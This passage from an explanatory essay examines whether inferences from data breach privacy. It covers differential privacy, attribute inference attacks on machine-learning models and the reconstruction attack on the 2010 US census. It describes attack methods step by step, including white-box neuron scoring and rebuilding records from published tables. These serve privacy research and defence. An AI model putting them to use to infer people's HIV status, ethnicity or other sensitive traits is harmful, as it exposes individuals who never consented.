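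Family searches produce many false leads too. *Bridging Disciplines to Form a New One*, a review of forensic genealogy, notes that second cousins share about 229 centimorgans of DNA on average (a measure of the length of shared stretches), but the amount ranges from 41 to 592, so a match is compatible with several relationships. Adoption, mistaken paternity and marriages between relatives confuse the trees further. *FIGGsolver* (Wein and Sommers, 2026) describes an algorithm that tells genealogists which branch to pursue next, and says that building the tree remains a key bottleneck. It also reports that cases involving Black or Hispanic people are typically harder to solve, because the matches are more distant and the records sparser. The 60% figure is therefore not a rate for everyone, or the share of people whom investigators would actually identify.

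Police can correct a wrong lead by testing the suspect's own DNA, but an employer or insurer who relies on proxies usually has no such check. If one of them assumed that everyone with three clues had the trait, it would be right about 216 of the 10,000 people in the table and wrong about 72. Those 72 would lose a job or pay a higher premium because of a condition they do not have, and withholding the true answer from the model would make these mistakes harder to notice.

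## The view that what returns is statistics, not disclosure

Some researchers accept that correlated data let people guess withheld facts, but deny that such a guess breaches anyone's privacy. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict HIV status from a patient's department and pharmacy, and an insurer uses it to conclude that a man probably has HIV, though the hospital never held his records. On this view, the model has disclosed nothing about him. It applied a relation between departments, pharmacies and HIV that was learned from other people and would be the same if he had never been born. These researchers conclude that privacy protection should cover only what someone could learn from a person's own record.

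Differential privacy expresses this idea mathematically, as a limit that a useful database can meet. Dwork, who proved that no useful database can meet Dalenius's goal, introduced it in 2006 with Frank McSherry and two other computer scientists.

### What epsilon promises

A differentially private method uses chance, usually by adding random noise, so that one person's record can change the probability of any result only slightly. A method M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ only in the contents of one person's record, and for any set of results S,

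Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here e is about 2.72, and the organisation chooses ε (epsilon). At ε = 0, the results would not depend on the data, so they would be useless. At ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.72 times as likely with Ruth's real record as with another record in its place.

Suppose the clinic wants to publish how many of its 1,000 patients have HIV. Ruth's employer knows the status of the other 999, of whom 19 have it, and thinks there is a 10% chance that Ruth has it too. If the clinic published the exact count, 20, the employer would know that Ruth has it. To achieve ε = 1, the clinic adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which averages one patient in size, and publishes a figure of, say, 20.4. That figure is 2.72 times as likely if the true count is 20 as it is if the true count is 19. The employer's odds rise from 1:9 to 2.72:9, which is a probability of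 about 23%. No published figure could raise it further. A figure of 19.5 would leave it at 10%, and a figure of 18 would lower it to about 4%.

The ceiling depends heavily on ε. For the same employer it would be 11% at ε = 0.1, 69% at ε = 3 and 94% at ε = 5, so a claim that something is differentially private means little without the value of ε. The ceiling also depends on which version of the definition the organisation uses. In versions that compare the data with and without a person's record, changing a record counts as one removal and one addition, and the ceiling at ε = 1 becomes 45%.

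Protection also weakens when several people's records contain the same secret. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) explains that a guarantee of ε for one person becomes kε for a group of k people. If the records of four relatives all reveal one inherited condition, a release at ε = 1 could raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that they have it from 10% to 86%. A secret contained in thousands of people's records has practically no protection.

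*What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) lists three threats that differential privacy addresses. The first is linkage, which means matching unnamed records to named ones. The second is differencing. If the clinic published the exact number of patients with HIV and the exact number excluding Ruth, anyone could subtract one from the other to learn whether she has HIV. The third is membership inference. Differential privacy does not prevent statistical inference, which means drawing conclusions about a person from patterns in a population.

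The 23% ceiling limits only what Ruth's own record can add to the employer's estimate. The employer already knew everyone else's status, so the initial 10% included whatever general statistics could contribute. People who start with less knowledge can learn much more from the same release, and *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy* (2025) notes that a comparable ceiling for them needs further assumptions.

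*Inferential or Differential* (2012) shows how published statistics can reveal information about an individual even if that person's record is left out. Suppose 400 people in a district attend an outpatient programme and 340 of them have HIV. A health service publishes both figures after adding noise with an average size of one patient to each. Dividing the second figure by the first still gives about 85%, because the noise is tiny compared with the counts. Anyone who knows that a neighbour attends the programme can now be about 85% sure that the neighbour has HIV. If the neighbour had HIV and had refused to be counted, the true figures would have been 399 and 339, and the result would still be about 85%.

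### Smoking and cancer

McSherry defended this limit in blog posts in 2016. According to *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy*, he distinguished "your secrets", which others can learn only from information you share, from "secrets about you", which include any sensitive fact about you, however others learn it. Differential privacy protects your secrets but gives no general guarantee for secrets about you. Ruth's random patient number is her secret. Her HIV status is a secret about her if her pharmacy and department are enough to suggest it.

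McSherry also questioned whether people are entitled to more protection. Preventing every inference about a person would stop others from using data and hold back science. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* reports that he called this stronger protection "forgettability", after the EU's right to be forgotten, and doubted that it is what people normally mean by privacy. He suggested people should perhaps expect privacy only for data they own.

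Ownership is clear enough for a patient number, but much less clear for a fact that involves two people. If Ruth and a colleague are friends, it is hard to say which of them owns that fact. *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy* makes this point about social network data. Relatives' DNA raises the same problem.

The best-known version of the argument is about smoking. Medical studies showed that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that a 40-year-old man smokes can infer that his risk of cancer is raised. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) argued that the studies did not violate his privacy, since researchers established the link before he was born. They said that calling this a violation would define science as an attack on privacy. Ten researchers signed the post, including Dwork and two of the other people who introduced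 differential privacy.

The ten signatories were responding to a working paper by Kenny and colleagues on the noise that the US Census Bureau planned to add to its 2020 figures. Kenny and colleagues used a standard method to guess the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. The method combines how common a surname is in each ethnic group with the ethnic make-up of the neighbourhood. The guesses were about as accurate with the noisy data as with the 2010 census data, and Kenny and colleagues concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy. The signatories replied that the system was behaving as it should, because it kept the general relation between name, place and ethnicity while hiding each respondent's answers.

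They added that such a prediction is not about the individual, because it changes if she moves to another neighbourhood or takes another name. This is the weaker part of their reply. A guess about a patient's HIV status based on her pharmacy would also change if she switched pharmacies, but while she uses that pharmacy the guess may be right, and an employer could act on it. The change shows that the method holds no record of her, but the prediction could still expose her.

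*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes explicit the underlying rule that an unwanted inference is a breach only if including the person's own data caused it. A statistical office can apply this rule by checking how the output of its own procedure would change if one record were different. This is more practical than applying Dalenius's standard, which counts any gain in accuracy as a disclosure and would require the office to consider what every potential reader of its tables already knows.

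### Testing the view against guesses made without the model

If models reveal only general relations, an attacker with access to a model should do no better than someone who knows those relations but has no model. People in the training data should also be no more exposed than people outside it.

Attribute inference attacks, which use a model and partial knowledge of a person to infer a sensitive attribute, seemed at first to contradict this. In 2014, Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues used a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug against blood clots, to infer patients' genetic markers. Applied to a version of the clinic's model that takes HIV status as an input, their method would start with an attacker who knows the rest of Ruth's row and that she missed her appointment.

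1. The attacker runs her row through the model twice, once marked HIV-positive and once HIV-negative. Suppose the model predicts that she will miss the appointment in the first case and attend in the second.
2. The attacker finds out how often the model makes each prediction for patients who really did miss theirs. Suppose it predicts "miss" for 70% of them and "attend" for 30%.
3. The attacker multiplies each percentage by how common the status is. If 2% of patients have HIV, the products are 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014 for positive and 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.294 for negative.
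4. The attacker picks the larger product, and so guesses that Ruth does not have HIV.

The guess is wrong, as it would be for every patient with HIV in this example, because the attribute is rare and the model's output is only weak evidence. The method also treats the attributes as independent, so it ignores the evidence from Ruth's pharmacy and department.

Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha (2017) studied how overfitting lets an attacker learn about training data. Their attribute attack fills in a person's row with each possible value of the unknown attribute, runs a membership test on each version, and picks the most common value among those that pass. They proved that attribute inference of this kind cannot succeed much where membership inference fails. They measured success as the difference in accuracy between people in the training data and people outside it. Differential privacy limits membership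 inference, so it also limits attribute inference by this measure, but an attack that exposed both groups equally well would score zero.

*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared such attacks with an imputation baseline, which is how well someone can guess the attribute from general statistics without the model. Imputation means filling gaps in a table with plausible values. The imputing attacker had some complete records of other people, trained a small neural network on them to predict the missing attribute, and applied it to the target.

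The researchers built two data sets. Texas-100X contains 925,128 patient records from 441 Texas hospitals, and models predicted which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. Census19 contains about 1.7 million records from a 2019 US Census Bureau survey, and models predicted whether someone earned more than $90,000 a year. Each model was trained on 50,000 records. The sensitive attribute was Hispanic ethnicity in the hospital data and race in the census data. Both models received it as an input, so the experiments do not show what happens when an organisation removes it.

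The earlier attacks performed poorly on accuracy. In the hospital data, imputation scored 72%, the same as always guessing "not Hispanic". Yeom's attack scored 58% and a newer one by Mehnaz and colleagues 60%. The best attack, at 74%, was an improved version of Yeom's that multiplied the model's confidence by the probabilities from imputation.

Average accuracy gives most weight to the majority, who may have little to hide. Jayaraman and Evans therefore measured how precisely an attacker could pick out members of the minority. The attacker ranked 10,000 patients from the training data and named the 100 it judged most likely to be Hispanic. Precision is the share of those 100 who were Hispanic. Picking at random would give a precision of 0.28.

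They also devised a stronger attack for someone with white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and internal numbers. The attacker takes patients whose ethnicity is known, marks them all as Hispanic, and runs them through the model. The attacker then finds the ten neurons (single numbers within a layer) that correlate most with whether the patient really is Hispanic, and uses them to score the targets. A decision tree can combine this score with the imputation estimate.

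| Precision among the top 100 | Attacker holds 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no model | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Model's outputs and imputation | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Model's neurons alone | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Model's neurons and imputation | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Neurons and imputation, differentially private training | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

An attacker with 5,000 records gained almost nothing from the model, since the difference between 0.62 and 0.64 is within the margin of error. An attacker with only 50 records did worse than random guessing without the model and was right about half the time with it. In the census data, where 6% of people were Asian, an attacker with 500 records reached a precision of 0.25 using imputation and 0.85 using the neurons.

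The white-box attack's method explains this pattern. The attacker marks every record as Hispanic, so the ethnicity column cannot distinguish one patient from another and the neurons must respond to the other columns. The weights contain relations between these columns and ethnicity that the model learned from 50,000 records. An attacker with few records can use the model in place of the missing ones.

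### Why noise did not help

Jayaraman and Evans tried two defences. The first was to remove the most exposed people from the training data. On average, they found 39 Hispanic patients who were unlikely to be Hispanic according to imputation but very likely according to the neurons. They deleted these patients' records and retrained the model. About 23 of the 39 remained exposed, although the new model had never received their records, and about 11 patients who had been safe became exposed.

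The second was differentially private training with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, where δ is a tiny allowance that many versions of the definition add to the right-hand side of the formula. The precision of the attacks barely changed. With neurons alone, it was 0.49 for people in the training data and 0.48 for people outside it, so being in the data made almost no difference, as differential privacy is meant to ensure. The noise hides each record's contribution, but it couldn't remove the relation between ethnicity and the other columns, because thousands of records support that relation. In the census model, the neurons' correlation with Asian race rose from 0.29 to 0.38. The noise also reduced the hospital model's accuracy on new patients from 46% to 30%.

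Yeom's measure of the attack's success, the difference between people inside and outside the training data, was 0.01 for the hospital model. But the difference in success between an attacker who used the neurons and one who relied on imputation was 0.22 when each had 50 records. *Attribute Inference Attacks Pose Distribution Inference Risk to Models*, a summary on Jayaraman's website, concludes that differential privacy bounds the first difference but not the second.

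Researchers call this leak distribution inference, which means learning facts about the population the training data came from. It supports the third view because the model revealed general relations, not particular records. But it weakens the comparison with smoking and cancer, because anyone can look up that smokers have a higher risk of cancer, while the relations in a hospital's records may be known only to the hospital. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that releasing the model adds no privacy risk when the relations are already public, but can add a serious one when they are not.

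### People who are easier to expose

Even an attacker who can only query a model may do better than these averages suggest by targeting the people whose sensitive attributes are easiest to infer. Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, traced much of the difference in attack success between groups to the correlation between the sensitive attribute and what the model predicts. They used a census model that predicts income, with marital status as the sensitive attribute. As they raised this correlation among women and lowered it among men over nine versions of the training data, the attacks became more successful on women and less successful on men.

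An outside attacker can estimate which groups are exposed without any data of their own. If most high earners in a group are married, the model will predict a high income more confidently when a row from that group lists "married" than when it lists "single". The attacker queries the same rows with both values and compares the gaps in confidence between groups. A large gap indicates a strong correlation, which makes the group an easier target. The resulting ranking of groups is a fact about the training data that the organisation may never have published.

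The same researchers question how reassuring the imputation baseline is. It assumes that the attacker has records much like the training data, but an outsider may have only records from a different population. In their experiments, imputation from such records did significantly worse than the attacks that query the model.

*Can we estimate privacy vulnerability of individual records?*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper by Kabir, Sultana and colleagues, examines single records rather than groups. It compares each person with the training records that have the same outcome and are most similar in the other columns. If the person's sensitive value is more common among these neighbours than in the data as a whole, the person is classed as vulnerable. For example, it is easy to guess that someone is married if the people most like them are married. This rule doesn't use a model, yet it correctly predicted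 whether an attack would succeed for between 88% and 99% of records. The result is strong evidence that exposure to this kind of attack comes mostly from the structure of the data, as the third view holds.

Their defence, VESL, changes what the model learns from that structure. It divides the training records into vulnerable and non-vulnerable groups. For each value of the sensitive attribute, it repeats records from the smaller group until the groups are the same size. It then spreads the records over five subsets, so that a person's neighbours mostly end up in different subsets, trains a model on each, and averages the five models' weights. It repeats this with five random splits, and the resulting models vote on each prediction. The table shows the results for an attack that uses the model's confidence scores to infer marital status in Census19 and in Adult, an older census data set, and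 sex in Texas-100X.

| | Census19 | Adult | Texas-100X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack accuracy, ordinary model | 66.4% | 70.0% | 68.6% |
| Attack accuracy, VESL | 37.0% | 62.8% | 55.6% |
| Imputation accuracy | 65.8% | 66.3% | 69.0% |
| Model's accuracy on its task, ordinary | 79.4% | 84.5% | 80.5% |
| Model's accuracy on its task, VESL | 76.4% | 79.1% | 76.1% |

The attribute has only two values, so an attacker who knew that the guesses behind the 37.0% figure were usually wrong could reverse them and be right 63% of the time. Reversing the guesses of another attack, which uses only the model's predicted labels, would give 64.9%. Both figures are slightly below the 65.8% that imputation achieves. Kabir and colleagues assumed that the attacker cannot see the model's weights, so VESL's results don't cover the neuron attack.

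VESL lowers accuracy by three to five percentage points and makes attacks less successful than the imputation baseline, so releasing the model adds little or nothing to what the attacker could already do. VESL does not protect anyone from imputation, which is still correct about two times in three.

### The case that the inference is the harm

Critics argue that a person whose secret comes out has lost something, whichever records revealed it. Cormode (2010), in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, tested how much an attacker could infer from differentially private counts alone. For each pair of values, such as "married" and "works more than 60 hours a week", the attacker asks how many people have both and gets a noisy answer. The attacker uses these answers to estimate the strength of each clue, then combines the clues about a target person as if they were independent.

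Cormode tried this attack, which took a few seconds, on 30,718 people in the Adult data and 10,108 people from a survey of internet use. Adding more noise reduced its accuracy only gradually, and it still had some success at ε = 0.01, a very strict privacy setting. The attack was about as accurate for people whose answers were not included in the counts. The attacker could also tell which guesses were reliable. In the Adult data, guesses about marital status had more than 80% confidence for roughly a quarter of the people, while guesses about occupation reached that level for only 1%. In some cases 85% of the confident guesses were right.

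Cormode agreed that none of this breaks the guarantee of differential privacy, but wrote that "an attack is in the eye of the beholder". An attacker who is now confident of someone's secret doesn't care whether that person took part in the study. Cormode also considered a genetic study with many participants that costs millions of dollars. No attacker would pay for one to expose a single person, but after it is published, any attacker can use the results for free. By Dalenius's standard, the release has caused a disclosure, because the attacker could not have made the inference without it.

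*Inferential or Differential* also argues that an organisation is responsible for accurate inferences drawn from the statistics it publishes, even when other people's records made those inferences possible. People give the organisation sensitive data because they trust it to protect them, and it has full control over what it publishes.

In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, the legal scholar Daniel Solove (2026) argues that inferences undermine privacy law in two ways. First, most privacy laws require organisations to tell people what data they collect, and rely on people to decide whether to share it. A patient who agrees to share which pharmacy and department they use has not agreed to share an HIV diagnosis, and cannot judge the risk without knowing what a company might infer. Second, many laws protect sensitive data, such as health data, more strictly than ordinary data. If a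 company can derive a diagnosis from ordinary purchases, it is nearly impossible to say which data are sensitive.

Solove's main example is the US retailer Target, which in 2012 was reported to have identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins. The father of a teenage girl complained that they were receiving advertisements for baby products, and later learned that she was pregnant. Differential privacy would not have helped her, because Target could have trained its model with strong protection for every other customer and still applied it to her purchases.

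Solove also cites studies that inferred people's race from their Facebook likes with 95% accuracy and their political party with 85%, and an overview of 327 studies of such inferences. These figures show that inference is widespread, but without a baseline they don't show how much the likes improved on guesses made without them.

### Which inferences people accept

People object to some inferences about themselves more than others. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, used a language model to draw inferences about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their chat histories. Each participant rated about 12 inferences. They chose half, and the researchers' software added those it scored as most sensitive. Across all 215 inferences, average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and participants reported curiosity more than distress. But 14 of the 18 gave a comfort score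 of 1 or 2 to at least one inference.

Participants were uncomfortable with 15 inferences that they considered accurate, as well as 22 that they considered inaccurate. One participant objected to a correct conclusion about legal records and gender identity, a sensitive subject in the current political climate. Participants were least comfortable with inferences they found both intrusive and surprising, which had an average comfort score of 1.7, compared with 3.2 for those that were intrusive but not surprising.

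Participants' comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 if the chatbot company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if outside services used it to take actions for the user. Participants explained that they had chosen to deal with the chatbot company and had accepted a trade.

The study is small, and its participants used chatbots often and knew a lot about AI. They also judged conclusions drawn from their own words, not from data about strangers. Still, their ratings do not fully match either side's position. The participants cared about who knew what had been inferred, whether they could have expected it, and what would happen next. They did not treat every inference as a violation, as a literal reading of Dalenius's standard would require, or ask whether their own record had influenced a model's training, which is the only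 question that differential privacy addresses.

### What counts as a breach

The two sides agree on most of the facts. Bun and colleagues, Cormode, and Jayaraman and Evans all accept that a model or a table can support accurate guesses about people who never contributed data, that differential privacy does not prevent such guesses, and that withholding one's own record gives little protection against them. They disagree about what to compare the outcome with.

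The insurer in the opening example used a model trained on other people to infer that a man has HIV. Supporters of differential privacy compare the model with one trained on the same data without his record. The data never included his record, so the two models are identical and they find no breach. Cormode, following Dalenius, compares the insurer's guess with what it could have guessed before the release, and finds a disclosure if the guess improved. Jayaraman and Evans ask whether the insurer could have done as well with the data it already had. Solove compares what the man agreed to reveal with what the insurer now believes.

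The smoking example is persuasive partly because the link between smoking and disease is public knowledge and shows only that a man who smokes is at higher risk. Most people would not say that a stranger who knows this has learned his medical history. The same argument would be much harder to accept if a private model were 96% sure of his diagnosis.

The choice of comparison also determines the remedy. If the harm comes from the person's own record, deleting the record or adding noise works. Jayaraman and Evans point out that if it comes from the population, an individual cannot prevent it by withholding data, so the remaining remedies are limits on who can access the model and technical limits on what it reveals. Keeping the weights private would have stopped the neuron attack on the hospital model, but it would not protect the man if the insurer can buy the model's predictions.

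## Whether individual records can be rebuilt from aggregate data

Replacing records with aggregates can still expose individual patients, although it looks like the safest of the clinic's five restrictions because the model receives only counts. Every count is a sum over individual records, and someone who has enough counts can sometimes work back to those records, which computer scientists call reconstruction. Where it succeeds, an outsider learns what particular people reported. This is a disclosure even under the third view, in which statistics about groups are harmless.

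### A block of three people

Suppose three people live on a city block: a woman of ethnic group A, a man of group B and a girl of group B. A census office publishes the number of residents by sex and group, by sex and age, and by group and age, but not by all three together.

| | Group A | Group B | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Male | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Adults | 1 | 1 | | |
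| Children | 0 | 1 | | |

With two sexes, two groups and two ages, a resident can be one of eight types. An outsider can work out how many there are of each:

1. The zeros show that the block has no males of group A, no boys and no children of group A. That leaves women of group A, women of group B, girls of group B and men of group B.
2. The one female of group A must be a woman, and the one male must be a man of group B.
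3. The block has one adult of group B. That is the man, so there are no women of group B.
4. The one female of group B must therefore be a girl.

Someone who knows only that one woman lives on the block can now tell that she belongs to group A, although no table lists adult women by group. Without the figures by group and age, the woman could belong to group B and the girl to group A.

Some blocks have more than one solution even with all three tables. If a block's residents are a woman and a boy of group A and a man and a girl of group B, every cell in the tables is 1. The tables would be the same if the residents were a man and a girl of group A and a woman and a boy of group B. An outsider could not tell which was true unless the office published more data, such as the ages of the females in group A.

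### Errors that are too small

Rounding or altering the counts makes reconstruction harder, but small errors do not prevent it. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved this in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003). In their model, each of n people in a database either has or lacks a secret trait. An outsider can pick any group and ask how many people in it have the trait. Each answer may be wrong by up to E.

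Suppose the outsider gets an answer for every possible group, and then looks for a list of guesses, one per person, that agrees with every answer to within E. At least one such list exists, because the true list qualifies. Any list that qualifies is wrong about at most 4E people. Suppose k people have the secret but are listed as lacking it. The true count for this group is k, and the count from the list is 0. The answer for the group is within E of both counts, so k is at most 2E. By the same argument, at most 2E people are wrongly listed as having the secret.

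If the clinic answered questions about which of its 1,000 patients missed an appointment last year, with errors of up to 10, the outsider could get at least 960 patients right. For a rare secret, the errors would have to be smaller. Only 20 patients have HIV, so guessing "no" for everyone is right for 980 patients, and the theorem guarantees a better result only if the errors are all below 5.

Nobody could ask about every group, since 1,000 people can form more than 10^300 groups. But Dinur and Nissim also proved that, for n people, asking about roughly n(log n)² randomly chosen groups is enough to recover nearly every secret in a reasonable computing time, as long as the errors grow more slowly than √n, which is about 32 for 1,000 patients. An organisation that wants to prevent this has to answer fewer questions or accept larger errors.

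Statistical offices publish counts by area and category, not for random groups, so the theorem does not show how much of a real census an outsider could recover.

### The attack on the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau tested whether individual records could be rebuilt from its own aggregate figures, and Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. The Bureau funded and supervised the work, and its employees and contractors carried it out.

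The 2010 census counted 308.7 million people. The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about them in 180 sets of tables, most of them for single census blocks, some of which have only one resident. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2022) describes the Bureau's main protection, which was swapping. Before making the tables, the Bureau exchanged the records of some households with those of nearby households that had the same number of people and adults. It was more likely to pick households that stood out from their neighbours.

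The Bureau kept the swapped file confidential. Researchers could get individual records only from a 10% sample in which every area had at least 100,000 people. The Bureau did not apply these limits to its tables because it assumed that aggregating the records protected the people in them.

Abowd and colleagues used 34 of the 180 table sets, which contain about 5 billion statistics, to rebuild five facts about each person: block, sex, age, race and Hispanic ethnicity. The method is the same as for the three-person block. Each published count becomes an equation in which the numbers of residents of certain types add up to that count. Optimisation software then searches for whole numbers that satisfy all the equations. One block in South Dakota can be solved without the software because it had only one resident. One table shows that the resident was White, another that he was a man aged 25 to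 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic.

Finding one solution proves little if there are others, so the researchers also calculated how much any two solutions for a block could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, they could not differ at all, so only one set of records fits the tables. An outsider could do the same calculation, because it uses only published data. One of these blocks, in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 12 Black residents and four White ones. Its only man aged 67 to 69 was White, so anyone who knew that a man of that age lived there could look up his race.

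In the remaining blocks, the only uncertainty was about race, ethnicity and exact age. Over the whole country, two solutions could differ in race or ethnicity for at most 20.1% of people. With 32 table sets instead of 34, only 65% of blocks had a single solution, so adding the last two sets exposed another 14.3 million people. Using more of the other 146 sets could only improve an outsider's reconstruction.

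These solutions are exact only if ages are grouped into 38 bands, which are single years up to 21 and mostly three to five years wide after that. They also match the swapped file, not necessarily the answers that people gave. With ages in bands, 91.9% of the reconstructed records matched the unswapped answers on all five facts, but only 46.6% did with exact ages.

The reconstructed records have no names, so the researchers matched them by block, sex and age to a list of people with names and addresses. They tried a list compiled from four commercial databases and, to represent a well-informed attacker, a more accurate one taken from the census itself, without race or ethnicity. If the list had a 68-year-old man on the Alabama block, the match would link his name to "White, not Hispanic". They then checked the results against the confidential answers.

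The closest analysis covered 3.4 million people on blocks with a single solution. Each was the only person of their sex and age band on the block, and differed in race or ethnicity from the block's largest group. With the accurate list, the attack matched 2.4 million of them and correctly inferred the race and ethnicity of 2.3 million (95%). With the commercial list, it was also right 95% of the time but found only 587,000 matches.

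Abowd and colleagues used race as an illustration, though neighbours can often see a person's race and many people would not mind if a stranger learned it. They did not attack the census's household tables, but they suggest that a similar attack on those tables could reveal same-sex marriages, adopted children, older people living alone, or tenants with more people in the home than the lease allows.

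### Whether the attack beats a guess

The Bureau had used earlier versions of these results in court to defend adding noise to the 2020 census. Using the most accurate list of names, it claimed about 180 million confirmed matches, or 58% of the population. According to the blog post *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming".

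Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had not compared its matches with the number expected by chance. They likened this omission to running a clinical trial without a control group. In their simulation, chance alone produced most of the matches. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, tried an even simpler method, assuming that everyone belongs to the majority race of their block. Francis argued that such guesses are not attacks because the Bureau intends census data to allow them.

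Abowd and colleagues later added two comparisons of this kind. One guesses the block's most common race and ethnicity for everyone, and the other guesses at random in proportion to the block's make-up. The table shows how often each method was right about the people it matched, using the accurate list of names.

| | Everyone matched | Matches among the 3.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 77.9% | 95.2% |
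| Guessing the most common | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Guessing in proportion | 66.3% | 20.2% |

The critics were right about the national figure, because reconstruction did barely better than guessing the most common race and ethnicity. With the commercial list it did worse, at 41.2% against 45.9% for guessing. The headline figure of 180 million was therefore a poor measure of how much the tables had exposed.

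But the averages don't show who is at risk. Abowd and colleagues describe a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident. Guessing "White" for everyone is right for nine of the ten but wrong for the Asian resident. All 3.4 million people are in that resident's position, and reconstruction was right about them far more often than either guess.

The researchers' reply also meets the third view's test, which compares what people can infer with and without a person's record. If the Asian resident's record were missing, the tables would give no indication that an Asian person lived on the block. The attacker therefore learns about such people from their own answers.

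In a response to a critic, Ruggles argued that a private investigator would give up after finding that most of the reconstructed data were wrong. Most of the data are wrong if ages must be exact, but not if ages are grouped into bands, and an investigator can tell in advance which blocks have only one solution.

Muralidhar (2022) raised a different problem in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*: many reconstructions fit the same tables. The analysis covered 338 men aged 25 to 29 in a census tract (a group of blocks) in Wyoming. The Bureau published their exact ages only for the tract as a whole, so an attacker has to distribute the ages among the blocks. For the tract's 13 Black non-Hispanic men alone, there are 308,880 ways to do this.

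Muralidhar produced ten reconstructions at random and matched each to a hypothetical list of names. In each reconstruction, about 78% of the men had a match, close to the Bureau's national rate. But on average, two reconstructions gave a record the same name only 16% of the time, and no record got the same name in all ten. In one block with ten of these men, only four were Black, but every man was listed as Black in at least one reconstruction.

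Muralidhar was right that the Bureau had to prove its solutions were unique, and that the reconstructed exact ages are not. Abowd and colleagues reply that attackers don't need exact ages. If only one man on a block is aged 25 to 29, his sex and age band identify him, and his race and ethnicity are the same in every reconstruction. This was true of 26 blocks in Muralidhar's tract. On the block with ten men, an attacker can't tell the men apart by age band, and so learns the mix of races but not each man's race. About 44% of Americans are the only person of their sex and age, or age band, on their block, so the attack seriously threatens many people but not everyone.

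The third criticism came from Kenny and colleagues' test on North Carolina voters, in which the new noise barely affected guesses based on names and neighbourhoods. Abowd and colleagues reply, as the ten privacy researchers did in 2021, that such guesses do not depend on the target's own answers.

One weakness in the Bureau's comparison is that neither of its guesses uses surnames. The attacker has a list of names, and a surname can be good evidence of someone's ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues consider the comparison fair because their attack does not use names either. But an attacker would use them, so 2.5% and 20.2% understate how accurate guessing could be without the tables. A guess from surnames would still have to be extremely accurate to match 95%.

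The 95% figure may be somewhat high for a real attacker. The researchers used the confidential answers to pick out the 3.4 million, but an outsider would have to use the reconstructed records, in which swapping had put some households on the wrong block. Many of these misplaced records would match nobody on the outsider's list, which would limit the mistakes.

### When an organisation publishes less

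The 2010 census is an extreme case, with almost 500 published statistics for every resident. Studies of genetic diseases also used to publish very large numbers of averages, which showed how common each genetic variant was among patients and among healthy volunteers. Abowd and Hawes describe a 2008 paper by Homer and colleagues, which showed that an outsider with a person's DNA and good reference data could tell from these averages whether the person was one of the patients. Within weeks of its publication, the US National Institutes of Health changed its rules so that studies needed participants' consent to make such averages public.

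Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2026), in *Automated Privacy Risk Estimation of Limited Fixed Aggregate Statistics*, tested the privacy risk when an organisation publishes fewer statistics than it has people in the data. Their attack, DeSIA, tries to infer one sensitive attribute of one person rather than rebuild the whole data set. It assumes that the attacker knows everything else in that person's record and that nobody else has that combination of values.

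DeSIA first checks whether the statistics allow only one value for the attribute, which can happen even if the rest of the data remains uncertain. In the three-person block, the tables of sex by group and sex by age leave two possibilities for the woman and the girl, but the only man must belong to group B. If several values are possible, DeSIA uses a machine-learning model to estimate which is most likely. The attacker trains this model on data about similar people, though DeSIA also performed well with artificial data.

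The researchers tested the attack on artificial person records that the Census Bureau had released, treating them as private. Before calculating the statistics, they replaced each person's sensitive attribute with a random value, so correlations with other attributes could not help the attack. Any success above chance therefore had to come from the statistics.

DeSIA had a true positive rate of 0.14 at a false positive rate of 0.001. For an attribute that people either have or lack, it correctly flagged 14% of those who had it and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of those who did not. If 2% of a population of 10,000 had the attribute and the same rates held, it would flag about 28 people correctly and 10 wrongly. DeSIA outperformed attacks that first reconstruct the data, including the Bureau's. Most people were safe from it at this strict threshold, but an organisation that looked only at average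 risk would overlook the people who were not.

Mao and colleagues also ran a version that kept the real correlations. An attacker with data on similar people could then guess the attribute almost perfectly without seeing any of the published statistics. The two versions separate the harms that the second and third views dispute. In the other version, the statistics reveal a person's own record, while in this one, general patterns are enough to guess the attribute.

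### Coarsening, suppression and noise compared

An office can protect its tables in three ways, and the three-person block shows how each can fail. One way is coarsening, which means merging categories. If the office merged adults and children, the remaining table of sex by group would still reveal that the only man belongs to group B. Merging the groups would protect him, but the tables would then contain nothing about ethnicity.

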